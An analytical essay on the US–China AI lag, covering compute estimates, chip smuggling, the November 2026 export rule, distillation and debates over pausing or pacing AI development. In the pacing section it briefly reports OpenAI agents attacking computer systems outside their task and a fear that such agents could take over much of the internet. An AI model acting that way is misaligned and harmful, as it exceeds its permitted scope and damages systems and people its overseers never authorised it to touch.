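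Forecasters therefore look at what drives progress on each side. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate the capabilities China develops with its own chips, researchers and data from those it derives from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). American companies and officials can try to cut off these US sources, so a lag that depends on them could change quickly.

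### From a chip shortage to a lag in months

A model's capability depends heavily on how much computation its developer used and how efficiently. Researchers multiply the two to get "effective compute". If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and the follower always has 1/k as much, then

lag in years = ln k / ln g

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that many Chinese developers have about a tenth of the computing power of the leading American ones, so k is 10. Epoch AI also finds that new AI computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts gains in algorithmic efficiency, meaning the same result from less computation, at about sixfold a year. Multiplying the two growth rates makes g about 15, which gives a lag of ten months. Each doubling of the chip gap adds about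 three months.

This rough calculation assumes that both sides have the same algorithms at the same time, and the tenfold gap comes partly from comparing Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing with that of two start-ups, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Alibaba and ByteDance, which run large cloud businesses, probably have more chips. But the formula shows how one side can have a tenth of the other's chips and still be less than a year behind, and why the lag can stay steady while both sides advance. Epoch AI tentatively explains the steady lag of recent years this way, because the overall gap in computing power doesn't seem to have changed much.

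### Counting the chips

Nobody publishes a full count of the world's AI chips. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch AI describes using earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports to work out how many chips of each model the main suppliers have sold. It then converts the totals into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the H100, a chip the American company Nvidia launched in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same method but warns that it is imperfect. For example, two chips with the same peak speed can do very different amounts of work if one has slower memory.

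Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's share alone at about a quarter. Chinese companies' share must be well below the remaining 29%, which also includes European companies and other American ones.

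Ownership doesn't show who uses the chips, because cloud companies rent them out. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that suppliers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of American chips from 2022 to 2025. About 9 million of these were available to rent, after subtracting sales to China, sales to companies with no cloud business and chips set aside for American AI laboratories. Chinese companies could rent from this pool, but they have to compete for it with customers from the rest of the world.

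### What Chinese factories can make

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Huawei is the main domestic alternative, but Epoch AI estimates that it will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. If it could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

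Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar figure from deliberately generous assumptions. It assumes Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Even at the assumed volumes, Huawei's output would equal 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls even though Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, because Nvidia's output grows faster.

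The immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Manufacturing is also slow. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei processor, compared with about three months for similar chips at Taiwan's TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited by Tom's Hardware. SMIC also gets fewer working chips from each wafer. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030, but Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's because Huawei can't use the most advanced production methods.

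Comparing Huawei with Nvidia leaves out other suppliers in both countries, and the American ones are very large. Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPU chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

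### Nvidia chips by other routes

If Chinese developers had only Huawei's chips, they would probably lag much further behind. Some Nvidia chips reach China illegally. A September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled through Malaysia.

Published model weights also contain evidence of which chips Chinese developers use. A developer starts training from random numbers, and the type of chip that generates them affects their exact values. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026) recovered traces of these starting values from published weights and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April matched Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation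 of chips, while the same companies' earlier models matched the older Hopper generation. American officials had already alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot used Blackwell chips. The match shows which chips generated the starting values, which makes it likely, but not certain, that the developers also trained the models on Blackwell. It doesn't show whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented abroad, for example in Malaysia.

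Renting chips abroad was legal for most of 2026. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) summarizes a report by The Information that Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot was also looking for capacity in Europe in early November, according to Hess's *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (2026).

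### The rule of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this route. BIS (2026) describes its purpose as stopping companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments. The law firm Morrison Foerster sets out the terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026):

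- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced American chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, added up over all the chips.
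- Data centres that work together as one system count as one.
- Data centres that already provide this much must get a licence within 90 days, which means by February 17, 2027.
- Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence unless the customer is American.

The threshold equals about 750 H100s or 330 Blackwell B200s. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10^24 operations to train R1. At a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, 750 H100s would take about five months to perform that many. A Chinese company could still use several unconnected data centres for experiments or for answering customers' questions, but it couldn't easily combine them for one large training run.

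Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources cited by Reuters in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). That would delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, until about mid-2027. If each new model is three months behind on release, a one-year gap between releases would also raise Moonshot's average lag from six months to nine. China's overall lag would grow by less if other Chinese companies released strong models in between.

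Moonshot's forecast describes a complete cutoff, which the rule may not cause. BIS could grant licences, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot is trying harder to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai is less exposed because it has partly opened its own data centre with Chinese chips. But there are early signs that the rule matters. Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). At late-October prices, that sum would have rented about 2,200 chips for a year, several times the new threshold.

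### What the investment totals leave out

Stanford HAI's AI Index puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. This exaggerates the difference in resources because it leaves out Chinese state funds, which invest heavily in technology companies. It also leaves out what large companies spend from their own revenue. Alibaba and Tencent pay for much of their AI work this way, and Google, Microsoft and Meta do the same on a larger scale. A full count would probably show a smaller ratio but still a large American lead.

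By contrast, China's total spending on research and development passed America's in 2024, when adjusted for price differences between the two countries. But that total covers every field from medicine to farming, so it is a better guide to China's scientific capacity than to its AI budget.

The price adjustment also makes more sense for salaries than for chips. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so a Chinese company can hire two or three for what an American company pays one. It gets no such discount on Nvidia chips, and since November it may not be able to rent enough of them at any price. Chip counts are therefore a better basis for forecasts than investment totals.

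### Learning from American models

Distillation lets a company with few chips benefit from another company's expensive training. The company sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. American companies also distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they object when rivals use false accounts or evade restrictions to distil their models.

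Developers distilled DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family by training them on its outputs. A version with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, scored 94.3% on a set of mathematics problems and 62.1% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 97.3% and 71.5% for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% and 33.8%. The smaller models kept much more of R1's skill at mathematics than of its scientific knowledge. Epoch AI concludes from this and similar cases that distillation can probably cut the computation needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but not tenfold.

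In 2026, Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. In figures from February and June compiled by SCSP, it attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to operators linked to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. In October, Reuters reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro and a new version of DeepSeek V4 had benefited from the distillation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026).

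The Chinese companies have given few public answers to these reports. Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately reply to Reuters's questions in November. SCSP records that Alibaba denied a separate allegation about supplying chips.

Anthropic competes with these companies and is the only source for the counts of exchanges. The number of exchanges is also not a measure of how much a company learned. Epoch AI suggests that MiniMax's 13 million exchanges may have yielded 100 billion tokens of text, or about 7,700 each, while distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens. At the same rate, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would have been far more than enough, but DeepSeek's 150,000 would have yielded only about 1.2 billion tokens. Some of the traffic may come from ordinary customers. Many people in China reach American models through "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from, and SCSP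 notes that using one doesn't prove a customer is distilling.

If distillation makes Chinese developers' computing power go three times as far, the effective gap in the earlier formula shrinks from tenfold to 3.3-fold, and the lag from about ten months to five. But distillation can't easily reduce the lag to zero, because a developer has to wait until it can use a model, then collect the model's answers and train on them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and the two Chinese models that reportedly drew on it followed on October 17 and 23, six to seven weeks later. That is fast, but American companies can lengthen the wait by keeping their best models private, and if they slowed down, a company that depended on their outputs would slow down too.

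A distilled model can do more than its teacher, however. Franzen reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on one of Artificial Analysis's indexes. Developers can distil several models into one and then improve it through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Distillation is therefore a good way to get close to the frontier, but to pass it a company needs its own research and enough chips to carry it out.

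### The nine-month forecast

At the end of November, news reports warned that China's lag could grow to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, linked the figure to export controls and the crackdown on distillation, but its basis appears to be narrower. According to The News International, DeepSeek researchers estimated internally in October that their company's lag of three to six months could grow to nine if they lost all access to distillation.

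The evidence for this is thin, since it is a second-hand report of one company's estimate, made before the November rule. The rough calculation above gives a similar answer, about ten months without distillation, but it assumes a tenfold shortage of chips, which may not be right for DeepSeek. A nine-month lag would not be unprecedented either, as Epoch AI has measured lags of up to 14 months since 2023. In July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, already put China's lag at six to 18 months and blamed a shortage of computing power, not talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*).

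There is better evidence that American safeguards have begun to slow Chinese companies. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but has not done so. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that defences against distillation were partly to blame. The new chip rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later. Constantin reports that Moonshot has responded to the defences at OpenAI and Anthropic by distilling models from Google and Meta instead. Unless all the leading American companies protect their models equally well, Chinese developers can switch to the least protected models.

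### Can better algorithms replace chips?

The strongest argument for China's prospects is that chips may matter less than they seem to. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders have typically overestimated how much computation it used. If a frontier model takes less computation than people thought, more companies can afford to train one.

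Chinese developers have a record of building capable models with fewer resources. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative. DeepSeek also developed GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers the same question several times and learns from the answers that score above the group's average. GRPO doesn't need the second large model that older methods often used to predict how well the first would do. In November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion, according to The Business Times.

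These gains narrow the gap only if American companies don't have them too. DeepSeek published its methods, so its rivals could adopt them. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, Chinese companies would have to stay about 15 months ahead of American ones to make up for a tenfold shortage of chips through better algorithms alone. There is no evidence that they are ahead. Epoch AI points out that many of the most important advances, including reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

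Finding better algorithms also takes chips. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Epoch AI finds that even MiniMax and Z.ai use more of it for experiments than for final training runs. A company with ten times as many chips can try more ideas and test them at the scale where they have to work. It can also run more copies of its best model to help with the research, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in chips stays the same.

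In April, Epoch AI judged that the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years. The November rule makes that forecast more plausible, if BIS enforces it. Beyond that, much depends on whether China can make enough of its own memory and processors. Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

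## What policies the size of the lead is used to justify

American politicians and AI executives cite the size of the lead over China when they argue about spending, regulation, export controls and the pace of AI development. Supporters of a policy often have very different estimates of the lead, and often share an estimate with the policy's opponents.

### The "Sputnik moment"

In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and alarmed Americans who had assumed their country led in technology. Within a year, Congress had created NASA and voted new money for science education. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

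1. China has nearly caught up with the United States in AI.
2. The country that leads in AI will gain a large economic and military advantage.
3. Research money would speed American developers up, and regulation would slow them down.
4. The United States should therefore spend more on research and regulate less.

David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar" and now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, has argued against regulation. In June 2026 he said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and could lose that lead by overregulating, according to Moriarty's *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026).

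The comparison with Sputnik overstates the first premise. The Soviet Union reached orbit before the United States, whereas R1 was, by Raschka's estimate, 130 days behind the American frontier on release. R1 also came out when the gap was unusually small, and the gap soon widened again.

In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Alibaba previewed a new Qwen model, the American lead seemingly shrank from months to weeks for the first time, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. By mid-September, newer American models had pushed it from third to ninth in Artificial Analysis's ranking, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Chinese models get the most attention on the day they are released, which is also when the lag is shortest, so people who follow the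 headlines will tend to underestimate the American lead.

Trump said in January 2026 that the United States was leading China "by a lot". *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) rated this half true because most experts put the lead at a few months. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put it at six months. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said Chinese companies take six to 18 months to match the best new American model. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, had said that China was "nanoseconds" behind. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the lead at three to six months.

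Trump and Bessent could both be right, because one was describing a gap in capability and the other a lag in time. At the recent pace of progress, a model six months ahead can complete tasks about three times as long, which some people would call a large lead.

Trump and Sacks also agree about regulation, although Trump calls the lead large and Sacks calls it small. Their conclusion therefore depends much more on the third premise than on the first. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* tests the third premise by estimating that proposed safety laws would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model. If American developers can train a model ten times as large as China's best, the laws would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times. By the formula that relates computing power to time, this shortens the lead by about three days.

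That estimate covers only the cost of complying. A law that forces a company to wait could cost far more, and a badly written one could have costs that nobody has estimated. But the claim that any safety regulation would eliminate a six-month lead is hard to defend.

The second premise is also open to question. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in frontier models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. None of the estimates in months can be used to answer that question, because they compare test scores.

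The gap between models is a poor basis for setting research funding as well. A government grant may take years to affect a product, while the gap between models changes every few weeks. China's large lead in highly cited AI papers is a better argument for more research money, since grants pay for much of the research behind such papers.

The alarm over R1 did not produce a programme like the one that followed Sputnik. Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1 and a week before the American stock market reacted. Tuquero notes that Trump's government later cut research funding and that its immigration crackdown has hurt international students.

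### Export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Around that time, some experts estimated that American AI was at least three years ahead of China's, according to Chow. Opponents and supporters of the controls agree that the lead is now much shorter, and both cite this as evidence for their position.

| | Opponents | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
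| Shared premise | Chinese models are only months behind | Chinese models are only months behind |
| Further premise | Effective controls would have kept China further behind | With more chips, China would already have caught up |
| Conclusion | The controls have failed, so loosen them | The controls are holding China back, so tighten them |

Sacks took the first position in June 2025, when he said that Chinese models were three to six months behind and that overly strict controls might backfire. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also argues against the controls, calling them sweeping and unilateral.

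Anthropic has been a prominent supporter of export controls. Days after R1 came out, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important", a line he discussed in an interview with ChinaTalk. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In May 2026, Anthropic published a paper with two scenarios for 2028, one with the United States holding a commanding lead and the other with China staying close. The company blames the present narrow gap on smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*.

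The gap alone can't settle this dispute. The effect of the controls is

effect = lag with controls − lag without controls

and analysts can only measure the first of these two lags. If China is seven months behind and would have been seven months behind anyway, the controls achieved nothing. If it would have been only two months behind, they added five months to the lead.

The rough formula converts a tenfold advantage in computing power into a ten-month lag. Using it to estimate the second lag would require knowing how large the advantage would have been without the controls. If it would have been only threefold, the controls would account for about five of the ten months. But threefold is a guess, because nobody knows how many more chips American companies would have had in an open market. They would probably have had more, since they spend much more on AI.

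The closest thing to an estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. According to Tuquero, it calculated that unrestricted exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 would make the American advantage in computing power shrink sharply. The calculation supports the view that controls affect how many chips China has. But it is a December 2025 forecast of computing power, so it doesn't show how far behind Chinese models would have been if the controls had never existed.

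Comparing the lead before and after the export controls doesn't show whether they worked either. The three-year figure for the earlier lead was an opinion, and Epoch AI has never measured a lag even half that long, so the apparent fall to a few months isn't good evidence that the controls failed. The early controls were also weak. Nvidia designed slightly slower chips that it could legally sell in China, and the US government didn't restrict those until October 2023.

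Chinese developers' complaints about a shortage of chips, such as those of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, are some of the best evidence that the export controls matter. These complaints make it unlikely that the controls have had no effect, but they don't show how many months of delay the controls have caused, and executives may blame chips for delays that have other causes.

*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, accuses Anthropic of holding its views on China like a religious doctrine, without considering evidence against them. The criticism has some force. If supporters of controls treat a narrow gap as proof that the United States needs tighter ones, and a wide gap as proof that the existing ones work, then no result could count against controls. Supporters could answer this by predicting, for example, that Chinese releases will slow down in 2027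 if BIS enforces the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres. If BIS enforces the rule and releases don't slow down, the case for controls will be weaker.

Opponents also argue that controls encourage China to make its own chips. ABC News reports that Chinese leaders call for technological self-reliance, but in 2017, five years before the controls, the government had already set out to lead the world in AI. Huawei's output is still tiny next to Nvidia's. If the controls eventually create a strong Chinese rival, the harm will come years from now, and no one can estimate it from today's lag.

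American policy has moved in both directions. On January 13, 2026, the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to China, with a 25% tariff and a limit of half the number it sells to American customers. On the same day, Trump said that the United States was leading "by a tremendous amount". Sheehan told Tuquero that the sales would erode the American advantage. As with regulation, the estimate of the lead did not determine the policy. Someone who believes the lead is large can argue that it would survive chip sales, and Sacks had already used a small lead to argue against strict controls.

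### How much of the lead a delay would use

Some people see the lead as time the United States could use to work on safety. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that every month of lead would matter for safety because countries in a tight race would feel forced to abandon caution.

Amodei made a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (autumn 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had made progress much faster since the summer. Second, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

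In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the period substantially. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment.

Amodei still opposes a pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's answer to the objection that China would catch up is that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. He supports three bills to tighten controls on chips and related technology.

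1. Safety research needs more time to keep up with AI's capabilities.
2. A waiting period would provide some of that time.
3. The American lead over China is longer than the delay.
4. The United States can therefore slow down without letting China overtake it.

The third premise depends directly on the size of the lead. The simplest way to test it is to assume that the wait delays American progress by its full length while China continues at the same speed.

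| Estimate of China's lag | Lag (months) | Left after 60 days | Left after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Mozilla, open models | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

A single wait would use up 64% to 97% of the lead if it is three months, as Raschka estimates, but only 28% to 42% if it is seven months, as Epoch AI estimates. Mozilla's estimate is probably the most relevant, because it is based on METR's software and machine-learning tasks, which are closer to AI research than most tests are. By that estimate, the wait would use up about half to two-thirds of the lead.

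This calculation overstates the cost of one wait. The company could still sell the new model, and its researchers could carry on working with the old one. If the new model would have made research s times as fast, a wait of w days sets the company back by

delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

A 90-day wait would delay research by about eight days if the new model would have made it 10% faster, 30 days if 50% faster, and 45 days if twice as fast. The rule would therefore delay research only slightly while AI contributes little to it, and by more as AI takes over the work.

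The delays would add up, however, because the company would have to wait again after each major advance. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the 60–90 day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. If they are right and China keeps its speed, the repeated waits would use up all of a three-month lead by the second milestone, and 50% to 71% of a seven-month one.

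### Hidden models and dependent followers

For this rule, the relevant lead is between the best models American and Chinese companies have, released or not. Outsiders can't measure it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release. The real lead may therefore be longer than the one measured in published tests.

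Slowing down could also distort the measurement. Suppose American companies are seven months ahead but begin to delay each model's release by four months. The published lag would fall towards three months, even though China had not caught up at all. Officials might then conclude that slowing down had erased more than half of the American lead.

China's speed may depend on American releases too. If half of Chinese progress came from distilling American models, delaying those models by 90 days would slow China by about 45 days, so the lead would shrink by only about 45 days. But Amodei's waiting period restricts how a company uses its new model and doesn't delay the model's release. An American company could release a model on the first day of the wait, and Chinese companies could use it in their research before its developer could. The rule would work better if companies also delayed the release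 or kept foreign developers from using the model.

A larger problem is that Amodei wants more time than the lead can provide. In September, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but every recent measurement puts the lead at less than a year. The lead can justify a short wait, but to gain a year or two without falling behind, the United States would also have to slow China down through export controls or an agreement.

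### Critics who want no slowdown

Sacks objects to Amodei's plan for reasons that have little to do with China. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. They don't need it, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to American rivals. Amodei also notes that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

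In November, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that the fixed costs would be unworkable for the many small, custom models that businesses use. This is a reasonable objection to mandatory audits if they apply to everyone, but a much weaker one to the waiting period, which would apply only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities.

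Sacks has also questioned the companies' motives. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that he suggested someone had "orchestrated" a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off much of the September debate. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in rules that burden its competitors, but that doesn't show whether its warnings are wrong or whether the lead is long enough to allow a delay.

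### Critics who want a longer halt

Lifland thinks that safety requires many years of slower progress, and the American lead is much shorter than that. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the lead. The lead therefore limits how long the United States can negotiate. Three months would leave very little time for a treaty, and even seven months would be short.

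Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says the driver needs to stop, not slow down a little. Häggström finds Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if dangerous levels were six model generations away, six such waits would total only 84 days. Lifland's model gives a smaller delay of about two to four weeks, which Lifland still considers worthwhile as practice.

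Some politicians now want a halt as well. In December, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and data-centre construction, and for an end to chip sales to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Ending chip sales might make a pause less risky by slowing China down, but it could also make China less willing to join the pause.

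Amodei again rejected a unilateral pause on December 6. He said the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China, and that the chances of China joining were "very low" but "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

### What Beijing concludes

Chinese officials have so far treated American proposals to slow AI development as attempts to keep China behind. The commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). In the same essay, Amodei had asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the state-run *Global Times* that Amodei wanted China's cooperation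 while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with China's open models.

Chinese academics had raised similar doubts before. After Anthropic called in June for leading laboratories to slow down or pause, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days before the call.

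Xiang points to a real conflict in Amodei's plan. Amodei says coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. But if both countries slowed down equally, China would stay behind, and its government has little reason to accept that when it aims to lead the world by 2030. Export controls may lengthen the lead, but they also give China a reason to distrust any agreement.

A narrow gap could make an agreement easier. A country three months behind gives up less by freezing its position than one three years behind. China might also prefer to negotiate now if it expects the chip shortage to increase its lag. But a country that thinks it is about to overtake its rival has good reason to wait. Liang's estimate of six to 18 months suggests that at least one leading Chinese developer doesn't expect China to overtake its rival soon.

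China's government also worries about AI. In September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could threaten the country's political security and make cyberattacks easier, naming Claude and GPT as examples, ABC News reported. China's leaders want to speed up AI development but have also called for a global framework to govern it. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the two governments start by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research. Later in September, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would not slow AI development, but both countries could use it without giving up any of their position.

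### Europe's conclusions from its own lag

Because Europe is behind, its politicians mostly argue about how to catch up. In a 2024 report for the European Commission, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi called for at least €750 billion a year in extra investment across the economy. He blamed Europe's weakness in technology partly on fragmented markets and burdensome regulation. In February 2025, weeks after R1, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI and said that the race was far from over. R1 could encourage those trying to catch up, because it showed that a company with far fewer chips than its American rivals could get close to them.

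In Bruegel's patent data, Europe's lag is more than twice as long as China's, which supports the claim that Europe has a problem but doesn't show which remedy would work. Bruegel lists regulation among the causes. The EU's AI Act can't have caused the lag, because it took effect in August 2024 and the patents date from 2019 to 2023, but older rules, such as those on data protection, might have contributed.

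Europe also has less to lose from a slowdown. At the end of November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact to keep AI under human control, and Hassabis endorsed the idea, according to VandeHei and Allen. In Nelson and Phelps's model of catch-up, when the frontier advances more slowly, every country that learns from the leader ends up less far behind in technology. A US slowdown could therefore help Europe gain ground, but it would also help China.

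## Whether the evidence describes a race

Most of these arguments assume that the United States and China are racing. A measured gap can't establish that, because it only shows where each country stands, and a race also requires a shared goal and a prize for reaching it first.

### What Beijing wants from AI

In the American debate, the goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution in Washington, told a House of Representatives committee in April that Chinese policymakers instead see AI as a tool for making the whole economy more productive. "AI Plus", a national programme from 2025, aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, science, education and government.

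China's AI Plus plan never mentions AGI, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The only commitment on AGI in China's latest Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, is to "explore development paths" for it. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so that line may refer only to versatile software.

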